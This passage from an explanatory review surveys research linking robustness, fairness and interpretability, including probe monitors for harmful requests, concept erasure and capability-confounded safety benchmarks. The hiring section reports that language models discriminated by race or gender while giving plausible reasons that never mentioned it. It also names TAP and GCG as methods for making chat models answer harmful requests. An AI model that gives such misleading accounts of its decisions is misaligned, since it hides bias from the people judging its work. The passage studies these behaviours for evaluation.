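| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |

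The linear probe failed on long inputs because it averages the scores of all tokens. If 20 tokens of a 100-token request score 10 and the other 80 score −1, the average is 1.2, and a probe with a threshold of 0 flags the request. If the same 20 tokens are in a 900,000-token input and the rest still score −1, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe doesn't flag it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this wasn't enough.

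Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but creates false alarms. If a harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, an input of 900,000 harmless tokens would trigger the probe about 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. One odd token is less likely to trigger it, and a relevant passage still stands out. This design did nearly as well as a probe trained on long inputs, which took 22 times the resources to train.

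Conversations were harder. The preferred probe still missed about a quarter of the harmful ones, even though its training data included conversations. The task itself may be part of the difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% when asked to judge the conversations directly. The error rates also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose using short inputs and a heavy penalty for false alarms. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, from the probe to Gemini led to fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

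### Do readable features generalise better?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that plain linear probes generalised better overall to data from a different distribution than probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features. The plain probes used logistic regression on the model's raw activations, which have no obvious meaning to a person. A sparse autoencoder's features can represent concepts, so one might expect them to remain useful when the wording changes. The study used two language models and 113 classification tasks, but this result comes from the eight tasks that also had test data from a different distribution, for example in another language.

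In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English texts, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a text with the phrase scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English texts but did not indicate this limit.

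Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to make the probes more robust by removing features that looked irrelevant. They had one language model describe the eight most important features for each task and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, far less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the failures therefore came from relevant features that stopped working on the new data, and removing spurious features would not have fixed those failures.

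The features did help find a fault in one dataset. In a task of telling AI-written text from human writing, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. The researchers then found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. But when they ran the plain linear probe on millions of other tokens, it too responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found the fault without a sparse autoencoder.

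## Do explanations help to find and remove unfairness?

Explanations that can show a model relies on a source tag or a stray full stop might also show that it relies on gender. But finding unfairness and removing it are separate tasks. A bank might learn from an explanation that its model penalises women but have no good way to stop it, or it might close the gap between women and men without learning the cause.

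Researchers have often claimed that explanations help to find and remove unfairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, collected 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. The table pairs each type with one of the survey's objections.

| Claim about explanations | Objection |
|---|---|
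| They help to achieve fairness in general | Definitions of fairness conflict, and a model that anyone can read may still be unfair |
| They let people report whether a model is fair | A model can ignore gender and still treat men and women unequally |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about fairness that researchers rarely state |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Removing group information can make a model worse for a minority |
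| They inform people's judgement of fairness | They can mislead, even when nobody intends it |
| They make people see a model as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair model |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | People often rely on a model too much or too little |

Deck and colleagues conclude that many of the claims are vague, give no moral reason for the kind of fairness they assume, or expect more than current methods can deliver. Nearly all the claims concern what people can do with explanations or how they respond to them, but only 29 of the 175 articles report studies of people. Some evidence suggests that explanations make people feel better informed. But in one study the survey cites, people's ratings of fairness depended mainly on whether the decision was favourable. In another, explanations raised the ratings even when the scenario presented the model as unfair.

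### What an explanation adds to a fairness statistic

An auditor needs only a bank's decisions and the applicants' genders to find out whether it approves men and women at the same rate. An explanation might also show why the rates differ, which would help someone judge whether the reason is acceptable. For example, two banks might both approve women at a lower rate, one because it penalises part-time work and the other because it penalises women's names.

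Many of the articles instead check whether an attribution method gives a protected attribute, such as gender, a high score, and treat a low score as a sign of fairness. Deck and colleagues explain that a low score is neither sufficient nor necessary for group fairness. The lender's model that looked only at postcodes shows why it isn't sufficient. The model never used the applicant's group, but it was far less accurate for one group than for the other.

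A model can be fair even if a sensitive feature has a high attribution score. Suppose students from wealthy families usually retake an admissions test and gain 50 points without becoming better prepared for college. A model that adds 50 points to everyone else's score compares the students more fairly, but an attribution method will correctly show that family wealth affects the result. A developer who treats this effect as a fault and removes it will make the model less fair to poorer students.

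Attributions are more useful when people already agree on which features a model may use, because an attribution can then show whether the model depends on a forbidden one. That agreement has to come from outside the explanation, just as individual fairness needs a separately chosen measure of how similar people are.

Counterfactual explanations can reveal a kind of unfairness that doesn't show up in approval rates. Suppose a bank refuses half of each group, but refused applicants in group A typically need to owe $1,000 less to qualify, while those in group B need to owe $5,000 less. *SoK*, a survey by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) of how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another, reports that explanation methods may give some groups advice that is harder to follow. How much an applicant must change is closely related to their distance from the decision boundary, which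 Nanda and colleagues used to measure how easily an attacker can change a person's result. A short distance makes an approved applicant easier to attack, but it helps a refused applicant who wants to qualify.

### When the explanation is wrong

A company that supplies explanations of its own model may have a reason to make the model look fair. Deck and colleagues cite several studies in which unfair models received innocuous explanations. Slack and colleagues (2020), for instance, showed that LIME and SHAP, another popular attribution method, can fail to reveal discrimination because they rely on a model's outputs for artificially altered inputs. Deck and colleagues also cite a proof that a person who receives a single explanation, without access to the model, can't tell whether it is true. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise argues that an auditor who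 can only send a model inputs and see its outputs can't reliably certify its fairness with explanations built from outside the model. Auditors can avoid this problem by comparing actual decisions, if they see all of them.

Explanations made in good faith can also mislead if the simpler model behind them, such as LIME's linear function, disagrees with the original model. One measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested whether fidelity is the same for different groups. The table gives their results for neural networks explained by LIME, in percentage points. Where there are more than two groups, the third column is an average over all pairs of groups.

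| Prediction | Groups | Difference in fidelity between groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The differences were at most 2.4 points for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear approximations suit a nearly linear model. SHAP had no gaps when it used all the model's features, since it then matches the model by construction, but gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features. People usually prefer short explanations, so this limit matters in practice.

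The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. In the income data, the explanations for one sex fell short of the overall average by a third of the difference between the sexes, which means that this sex made up about two thirds of the people.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how errors in an explanation distort a fairness audit. Let $B$ be the original model and $E$ the simpler one that explains it, and let $\bar e_g$ be the average of $E(x)-B(x)$ in group $g$. Then

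$$\text{gap}(E)-\text{gap}(B)=\bar e_1-\bar e_0$$

where "gap" means the difference in approval rates between groups 1 and 0. Suppose the original model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. The simpler model disagrees with it about 10% of the people in each group, but all of these disagreements are refusals for men and approvals for women. It therefore approves 50% of both. Its fidelity is 90% for men and women alike, yet an auditor who studied only the explanation would see no gap where the real one is 20 points. Equal fidelity isn't enough if the errors go in opposite directions.

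A method from robustness research reduced some of the differences in fidelity. It trains LIME's approximation once, finds the examples where the approximation's predictions differ from the model's, and trains it again with more copies of those examples. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the income data, and only at the 10% level. Giving each group equal weight in training made little overall difference to explanations based on decision trees.

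Making the original model fairer had a mixed effect on the difference in fidelity between groups. For decision-tree explanations of the bar exam model, the difference fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But when fidelity was measured by AUC, which compares how the original model and the tree rank people, the difference rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. Making a model fairer therefore doesn't guarantee equally good explanations for every group.

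### Reasons that never mention race

Language models can also state reasons for their decisions in words. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether such reasons reveal discrimination in hiring. They gave models real CVs from IT workers and changed the names so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or white candidate, or from a woman or man. Any consistent difference in how often a model recommended an interview must come from the name.

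Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and Karvonen and Marks averaged the results across the four. In simple prompts, these instructions nearly eliminated the differences. The differences returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from about 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any of the averaged results was 12 points.

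When gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing those phrases left the gaps in the three commercial models about as large.

Asking these models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender and had GPT-4o review it, but found none. They then looked at 63 CVs where changing the name had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of those cases either.

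Comparing the models' decisions revealed the bias. A recruiter who read only the models' explanations would have missed it, because the explanations gave plausible remarks about each candidate's experience. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may have larger or smaller gaps, but a recruiter would still need to test them with realistic prompts. Like the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues recommended, this test revealed behaviour that a simpler one had missed.

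### Removing a concept from a model's activations

Several methods in Deck and colleagues' survey remove a protected attribute from the model's inputs once an attribution method has flagged it. This repair fails if the model can infer the attribute from other inputs, as with Amazon's hiring tool.

Concept erasure instead tries to remove the information from the model's activations, whichever inputs it came from. Karvonen and Marks trace the technique to Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who wanted to edit representations so that no linear classifier could recover a protected attribute. Their method repeatedly finds a direction that predicts the attribute and removes that direction from the representations.

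Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each text, and these average $(4,\,2)$ for texts about men and $(0,\,-1)$ for texts about women. The difference between the averages is $(4,\,3)$. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $u=(0.8,\,0.6)$. The product $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far an activation $v$ lies along this direction. It is 4.4 for the men's average and −0.6 for the women's.

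The simplest edit removes this component completely. A gentler one, called affine concept editing, sets it to a neutral value $b$, halfway between the two groups:

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

Here $b=1.9$. The men's and women's averages each move by 2.5, in opposite directions, and meet at $(2,\,0.5)$. Removing the component completely, by setting $b=0$, would also make the averages meet, but at $(0.48,\,-0.64)$. That is much closer to the women's average, so the men's average would move by 4.4 instead of 2.5, and this larger change may disrupt the later layers more.

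LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues, builds on the fact that equal averages are enough for perfect linear erasure. When the averages are equal, a linear classifier trained with an ordinary loss does best by giving everyone the same prediction. But a nonlinear classifier may still identify gender. If all the edited activations for women were at the midpoint and those for men were 3 units to either side of it, a classifier that measured distance from the midpoint would be right every time. A later layer of the network might do the same.

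Erasure can also test what a model uses, which a probe alone can't do. If erasing information about gender changes the model's decisions, they probably depended on it. A careful researcher would also erase an unrelated direction in a separate test, to check that the decisions didn't change just because the edit damaged the network.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) presents SHIFT, a method that removes individual features instead of a direction calculated from labelled groups. A person inspects the features that affect a classifier's answers and switches off those that should be irrelevant. Marks and his colleagues used SHIFT to remove gender-related features from a classifier that predicts people's professions. The method does not need examples labelled by gender, but the person has to recognise every feature related to gender. A feature for women's names would be easy to spot,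 but one that responds to the name of a women's college might seem to be about education.

### Editing the hiring models

Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing to reduce the gaps in hiring decisions. They calculated directions for race and gender from the average activations on artificial scenarios, written by a language model, that differed only in the person's demographic details. They then edited the activations at every layer and token while the models read real CVs. Using different data for the two steps tested whether the directions would work in an unfamiliar setting.

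They tested the edit on four open models, because it requires access to the activations. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including when prompts combined details about General Motors with a demand for only the best candidates. Anti-bias instructions alone had left gaps of up to 7.6 points in these harder tests.

The edit also worked when the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal prestige or location as well as race, so this difference alone didn't prove that the models were inferring race. But the edit greatly reduced the difference, even though its directions were derived from explicit demographic information and not from colleges. Karvonen and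 Marks regard this as their best evidence that race was responsible.

Setting the directions to a neutral value lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The average acceptance rate in prompts that had caused no bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Removing the directions completely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

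The edit only partly erases race and gender. To limit the damage to the Gemma-3 models, Karvonen and Marks divided each component of the difference between averages by its standard deviation before using it as a direction. In the two-dimensional example, if the second number varied three times as much as the first, the direction would change from $(4,\,3)$ to $(4,\,1)$. Moving activations along the new direction would no longer make the two averages meet, so a linear classifier could still tell the groups apart to some extent. The experiment shows that a partial edit can be enough to make decisions nearly equal.

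This is good evidence that a technique from interpretability research can improve fairness, because the researchers measured the same models on the same CVs before and after the edit. But the edit didn't require anyone to read an explanation, only to apply arithmetic to an idea from interpretability research, that models often represent concepts as directions. The main baseline was prompting, so the results don't show whether the edit works better than retraining the models.

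Independent tests would be valuable because the closest earlier result was weaker. Nguyen and Tan (2025), whom Karvonen and Marks cite, used a different method to remove racial information from two smaller language models. The method reduced bias by about half and worked poorly when the prompt template changed. Karvonen and Marks considered only Black and white candidates and two genders, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

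Like other forms of individual fairness, treating identical CVs equally doesn't guarantee demographic parity. In some tasks, a model needs group information to be fair, as with the students who couldn't afford to retake a test. Deck and colleagues give the example of hate speech, whose language depends on the group it targets. A detector that ignores the target may learn patterns that fit the largest group and miss attacks on other groups.

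### Does a simple rule treat people more fairly?

A developer could avoid the need for explanations by building a model simple enough for anyone to read and check for discrimination. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity itself can disadvantage a group.

In their mathematical model, a college ranks applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D and admits those at the top. An applicant's true quality depends on their features but not on their group. Efficiency is the average quality of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D. A simple rule divides applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average quality as their score.

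Suppose 200 people apply for 50 places.

| Exam | Essay | Quality | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| High | Weak | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Low | Strong | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Low | Weak | 30 | 15 | 50 |

The college ignores the essays to keep its rule simple. It chooses 50 applicants at random from the 100 with high exam scores, 30 of whom are from group D. The next table compares this rule with three others.

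| Rule | Average quality | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 80.0 | 30% |
| Exam and group | 81.4 | 0% |
| Exam, plus essays for D only | 81.1 | 38% |
| Exam and essay for everyone | 90.0 | 20% |

The rule that uses essays only for group D first admits the 10 applicants from that group with high exam scores and strong essays. It fills the other 40 places at random from the remaining 90 applicants with high scores. Compared with the exam-only rule, it selects better applicants, and more of them from group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule can be improved in this way. The improved rule is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some.

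They also show that ignoring a relevant feature can create an incentive to discriminate, because group membership becomes a useful substitute for it. Among applicants with high exam scores, the average quality is 81.4 in group A and 76.7 in group D, because fewer people in group D have strong essays. A college that can't see the essays but wants the best students can therefore do better by preferring group A, and in this example it admits nobody from group D. If the college read everyone's essay, knowing an applicant's group would add no information about their quality.

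These results don't imply that complex models are fairer than simple ones. Reading everyone's essay gives the highest quality but gives group D a smaller share of places than the exam-only rule does. The rule that improves both quality and group D's share treats the two groups differently, which may be illegal if the groups are defined by race or gender, though colleges often consider other kinds of disadvantage. Removing group membership from a model would prevent it from using either the rule that excludes group D or the rule that helps group D.

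The proofs assume that better combinations of features are relatively more common in group A, that every combination occurs in both groups, and that no two averages are equal by coincidence. They also assume that group membership doesn't affect quality once all the features are known. This is the strongest assumption, and it fails in the example of the retaken tests, where the same score indicates better preparation in a student who took the test only once.

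Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a real case that fits their argument. Some US localities banned employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, hoping to help people who had them. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial differences in callbacks increased after the bans. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the records relied on race instead.

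Simplifying a model reduces equity more on some data than on others. Ferry and colleagues describe experiments that varied the number of features a classifier could use and measured its group fairness. The effect on fairness depended mainly on how the protected attribute, the other features and the label were correlated. For example, if nearly every applicant with a high exam score also wrote a strong essay, a college could ignore the essays and admit almost the same people.

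## When all three are measured on the same models, do they rise together?

Most of the experiments so far changed one property of a model and measured one other. A developer choosing between models needs all three measured on the same models to see how robustness, fairness and interpretability vary together. Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as loan records. They knew of no earlier study covering all these properties for several kinds of model and several datasets.

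### Four kinds of model on eight datasets

Singh and colleagues compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, with a basic neural network and with random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. Their eight datasets ranged from about 300 heart patients to more than a million US mortgage applications. For seven of them, they held back a part that differed from the rest. For example, they trained models to predict who had a bank account in Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, then also tested them on people in Uganda.

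They measured fairness by disparate impact, the rate of good outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group, so 1 means equal rates. They measured resistance to attack by the average size of the smallest change an attack needed to flip a prediction. They measured interpretability by the faithfulness of LIME's explanations, which is the correlation between LIME's score for each feature and that feature's effect on the model's confidence. For example, if LIME gives income 0.6, debts 0.3 and age 0.1, and the actual effects are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01, the correlation is 0.96 and the explanation is close to faithful.

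| | Accuracy | Faithfulness of explanations | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Often poor | Usually best | Poor |
| Random forest | Good | Usually second | Among the best |
| Gradient boosting | Usually best | Poor | Among the best |
| Neural network | Usually poor | Usually worst | Often worst |

No kind of model was best on every measure, and the models had no consistent ranking on fairness. On the mortgage data, logistic regression had a disparate impact of 0.25, meaning it approved Black applicants at a quarter of the rate of White applicants. Gradient boosting scored 0.95. The lenders' own decisions had a ratio of 0.91, so logistic regression greatly widened the gap. On a bank's marketing data, two kinds of model were biased against young people and the other two against older people.

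Singh and colleagues then tried to make the models fairer by reweighing the training data, so that the outcome no longer depended on the group. Lenders had approved 93.6% of all mortgage applications but only 85.7% of those from Black applicants. The usual formula gives each approved Black applicant a weight of 93.6/85.7, or 1.09, and each refused one a weight of 6.4/14.3, or 0.45. These weights raise Black applicants' weighted approval rate to 93.6%.

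Reweighing made the models substantially fairer, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The explanations changed little, though they often became less faithful for neural networks. Resistance to attack tended to fall, sometimes markedly, although it rose in a few cases. This is direct evidence that improving fairness need not improve robustness, because it compares the same kinds of model before and after reweighing.

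On the shifted data, fairness and resistance to attack both dropped a lot, and accuracy fell by 10–15% for some models and datasets. But part of the change in fairness came from differences between the populations. In the census records of US-born people, 26.9% of White people and 13.9% of others had high incomes. Among people born elsewhere, the figures were 17.4% and 23%. Even a model that predicted every income correctly would have had a disparate impact of 0.52 for US-born people and 1.32 for those born elsewhere.

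The samples were also small. In each of five runs, Singh and colleagues tested explanations on 50 records and attacks on 20. The shifted part of one credit dataset contained 37 people, 7 of them women, so changing the decision for one woman would change the women's approval rate by 14 percentage points. The results are enough to show that no one kind of model is best at everything, but not to estimate how much robustness a developer loses by reweighing.

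### More than 500 image classifiers

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study with a narrower scope. It evaluated more than 500 models that recognise animals in photographs from automatic cameras, land use in satellite images, or cancer in tissue images. It measured accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, adversarial robustness, calibration, and the ability to flag inputs unlike the training data. It did not measure fairness or interpretability, and lists this as a limitation. The results can therefore show whether different kinds of robustness improve together, but not whether robustness, fairness and interpretability do.

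Corso and colleagues defined each robustness score as a share of ordinary accuracy:

$$s=\frac{\text{accuracy on shifted or attacked images}}{\text{accuracy on ordinary images}}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8 for robustness, while one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. With this definition, high accuracy doesn't guarantee a high robustness score, and an inaccurate model can look robust.

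They sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its members' scores. They then calculated how well one score predicted another. For most pairs, one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other ($R^2 < 0.2$). The main exception was a positive relationship between calibration and robustness to distribution shift. Like D'Amour and colleagues, they conclude that training for one property leaves the others largely undetermined.

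Subtracting the averages also removes any benefit that a training method brings to every model in its group, so a method could raise all five scores without these correlations showing it. The table therefore compares the methods themselves. Its last column gives the difference between the best model in each group and the best ordinary model, using the average of the five scores, each from 0 to 1.

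| Method | Scores it improved | Gain in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several models | All except flagging unfamiliar inputs | 0.12 |
| Altering training images at random | All except ordinary accuracy | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning a pre-trained model | Shift, calibration, flagging unfamiliar inputs | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | Adversarial robustness | – |
| Temperature scaling | Calibration | – |
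| Group DRO, IRM and a similar method | None consistently | – |

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It changes how confident the model is but not which answer it gives, so accuracy stays the same. The gains in the table are probably somewhat inflated, because a group with more models has more chances to produce a high score. For the combined models, Corso and colleagues also chose the best of 50 random combinations each time.

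CSET, the Georgetown University policy research centre that funded the study, said in its summary that almost all the training changes improved only one metric. This fits the results for adversarial training and temperature scaling. But the paper reports broad gains from combining models and from random alterations, including, contrary to the summary, better calibration from the alterations.

### What pre-training improves

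A developer who uses pre-training starts with a model that has already learned from a large general collection of images, then fine-tunes it on the task. In the detailed results, pre-training generally improved robustness to distribution shift, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but not resistance to attack. On the tissue images, the pre-trained models were considerably easier to attack than the ordinary ones. Corso and colleagues suspect that this was because the pre-trained models were so large, but they did not test it. Despite the attack results, CSET calls pre-training the most promising approach and states that it improved all the reliability metrics while slightly reducing ordinary accuracy.

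All four types of pre-training brought substantial benefits, whether the models had learned from labelled photographs, from hashtags, from captions, or by filling in missing parts of images. Corso and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear. One possibility is that a model trained on many kinds of picture already has useful features for recognising the animal, and so depends less on learning the background.

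Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit. Corso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fine-tuned model was right on 86.2% of ordinary test photographs but only 68.6% of photographs from five shifted datasets. Averaging its parameters with those of the model before fine-tuning raised the figures to 87.1% and 77.4%. This improved both accuracy and robustness, so the two don't have to trade off.

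Pre-training may not also make models fairer. CSET warns that developers often build on models that other people trained, and may not know what biases the training data contained. Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP to show how a fault in one such model can carry over to a classifier built on it. CSET also points out that improving the properties developers measure may not improve any others.

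### Thirty language models

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an early study, found a much closer relationship. It used HELM, a set of tests for comparing models under the same conditions, to evaluate 30 models from 12 organisations. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all the tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did best on all three.

The definitions explain much of this. HELM measures robustness as a model's accuracy on the worst of several altered versions of each question, such as one with typing errors. It measures fairness the same way, but with alterations such as a change of dialect. Both are therefore measures of accuracy under harder conditions. On question answering, models typically lost 5 to 10 percentage points to either kind of change. A model that starts at 80% accuracy and loses that much will still score higher on both measures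 than one that starts at 40%.

One exception was TNLG v2, which was among the most accurate models on a test about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers altered the questions. Rankings can also change when stability is measured separately from accuracy. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 3 70B and another recent model were among the most accurate it tested but only moderately robust, while the older Flan-T5-XXL was the most robust.

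In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the relationship between accuracy and fairness was positive or negative depending on the test. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some ambiguous questions. One might mention a young and an old applicant and ask which of them was bad with computers, without giving any information about their skills. The three models with the highest accuracy on BBQ were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices.

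Another result shows why it helps to measure fairness and robustness together. In a test of recognising toxic comments, the model OPT correctly classified 51.3% of comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of those that mentioned White people. These figures are nearly equal, though neither is much better than guessing. When the comments were altered, accuracy fell to 8.8% for those about Black people and 24.3% for those about White people. This difference closely resembles the robustness bias that Nanda and colleagues found with photographs.

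### General ability can raise both scores

Even a strong correlation across models doesn't show that improving one property will improve another. In the invented example below, models A to D differ mainly in general ability, and a developer then trains model C to be fairer.

| Model | General ability | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 54 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 63 |
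| D | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| C after fairness training | 70 | 80 | 61 |

Among the first four models, fairness and robustness are perfectly correlated. But when training raises C's fairness from 70 to 80, its robustness falls slightly instead of rising to 72, the robustness of model D, which also has a fairness score of 80. D is more robust because it is more able, and the fairness training didn't make C more able.

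The correlation is still useful to a customer choosing among finished models, because D is the best choice on both measures. A developer could also raise both scores by building a more capable model. But the correlation can't predict the effect of an intervention that leaves ability unchanged, so the developer has to measure the model before and after the intervention.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how strongly this confounder affects real tests. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general capability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. This combination, which they call the capabilities score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, treating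 correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

| Test | Property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.373 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Bias | 0.285 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias | 0.332 |
| Winogender | Bias | 0.756 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Bias | 0.768 |
| TAP | Robustness | −0.428 |
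| GCG | Robustness | −0.284 |
| AdvGLUE | Robustness | 0.655 |
| ANLI | Robustness | 0.815 |

In all these tests, a higher score means a fairer or more robust model. The two halves of BBQ differ so much because the unambiguous questions contain the answer. If the text states that the young applicant had never used a computer, the model only has to read carefully, which more capable models do better. The robustness tests divide in a similar way. ANLI consists of reasoning problems that people wrote to fool models from several years earlier. TAP and GCG are methods for finding prompts that make a chat model answer harmful requests, and more capable models were no better at resisting them.

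Ren and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate how much correlation ability alone would produce. If fairness and robustness have correlations $r_{FC}$ and $r_{RC}$ with capability $C$, their correlation after allowing for capability is

$$r_{FR\cdot C}=\frac{r_{FR}-r_{FC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}$$

This is zero when $r_{FR}=r_{FC}\,r_{RC}$. For the unambiguous BBQ questions and ANLI, the product is 0.768 × 0.815, or about 0.63. These tests of "fairness" and "robustness" could therefore correlate fairly strongly even if they had nothing in common except ability. For the ambiguous BBQ questions and GCG, the product is only 0.11.

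The same split appeared among image models. Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.979, while resistance to gradient-based attacks among 63 adversarially trained models correlated with it at −0.418. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety test report its correlation with capability. They add that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that measures nothing useful could also have one.

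These relationships can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may once have measured something distinct from general ability, and the models they tested are now more than two years old. But the choice of test still matters. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) describes TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as a measure of factual calibration. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.812 between TruthfulQA scores and capability, so a lower score after retraining may only reflect a loss of general capability.

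More recent results for models that handle both images and text are similar. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between general ability and an overall trustworthiness score, which covers truthfulness, robustness, fairness, privacy and safety. Ability therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the overall score. But most of the more specific scores were only weakly correlated with one another, so the overall score could rise from one model to the next while fairness stayed the same or got worse.

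### Before and after preference training

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself avoids much of this problem. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) made this comparison in *More RLHF, More Trust?* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of responses and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. They took four open models with 1.4 to about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned each on the preferred responses, and then applied one of two standard preference algorithms. They tested the models before and after each step.

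| Property | Average change after RLHF |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 31% better |
| Toxic language | Almost none |
| Leaking private information | 12% worse |
| Truthfulness | 25% worse |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% worse |

These are relative changes. The models went from agreeing with less than 40% of stereotyped statements to agreeing with more than 80%, with most of the increase in the first step. They had improved on one property that people associate with trustworthiness while getting much worse on another. Human preferences are therefore not a general remedy, at least when the people choosing between responses were not asked to consider bias.

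However, RLHF could have produced part of both results simply by making the models say "yes" more often. To measure bias, Li and colleagues counted how often the models agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. To measure ethics, they described immoral actions and asked whether each was against human morality, so "yes" was always the right answer. Suppose the only change was that a model said "yes" to 62% of all questions instead of 43%. Its errors on the ethics test would fall from 57% to 38%, close to the average that Li and colleagues found, and its bias score would rise from 43% to 62%. The real increase in bias was larger, so this can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF made the models more inclined to agree with users, but only to explain the bias result. Adding immoral-sounding questions whose right answer is "no" would help to separate a greater tendency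 to say "yes" from a real improvement in ethics.

Refusals can have a similar effect. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025), a study of models that store their parameters with fewer digits to save memory, notes that most tests of trustworthiness count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a change in training makes a model refuse less often, several scores may improve together even if the answers it gives are no better. The study therefore records refusals separately.

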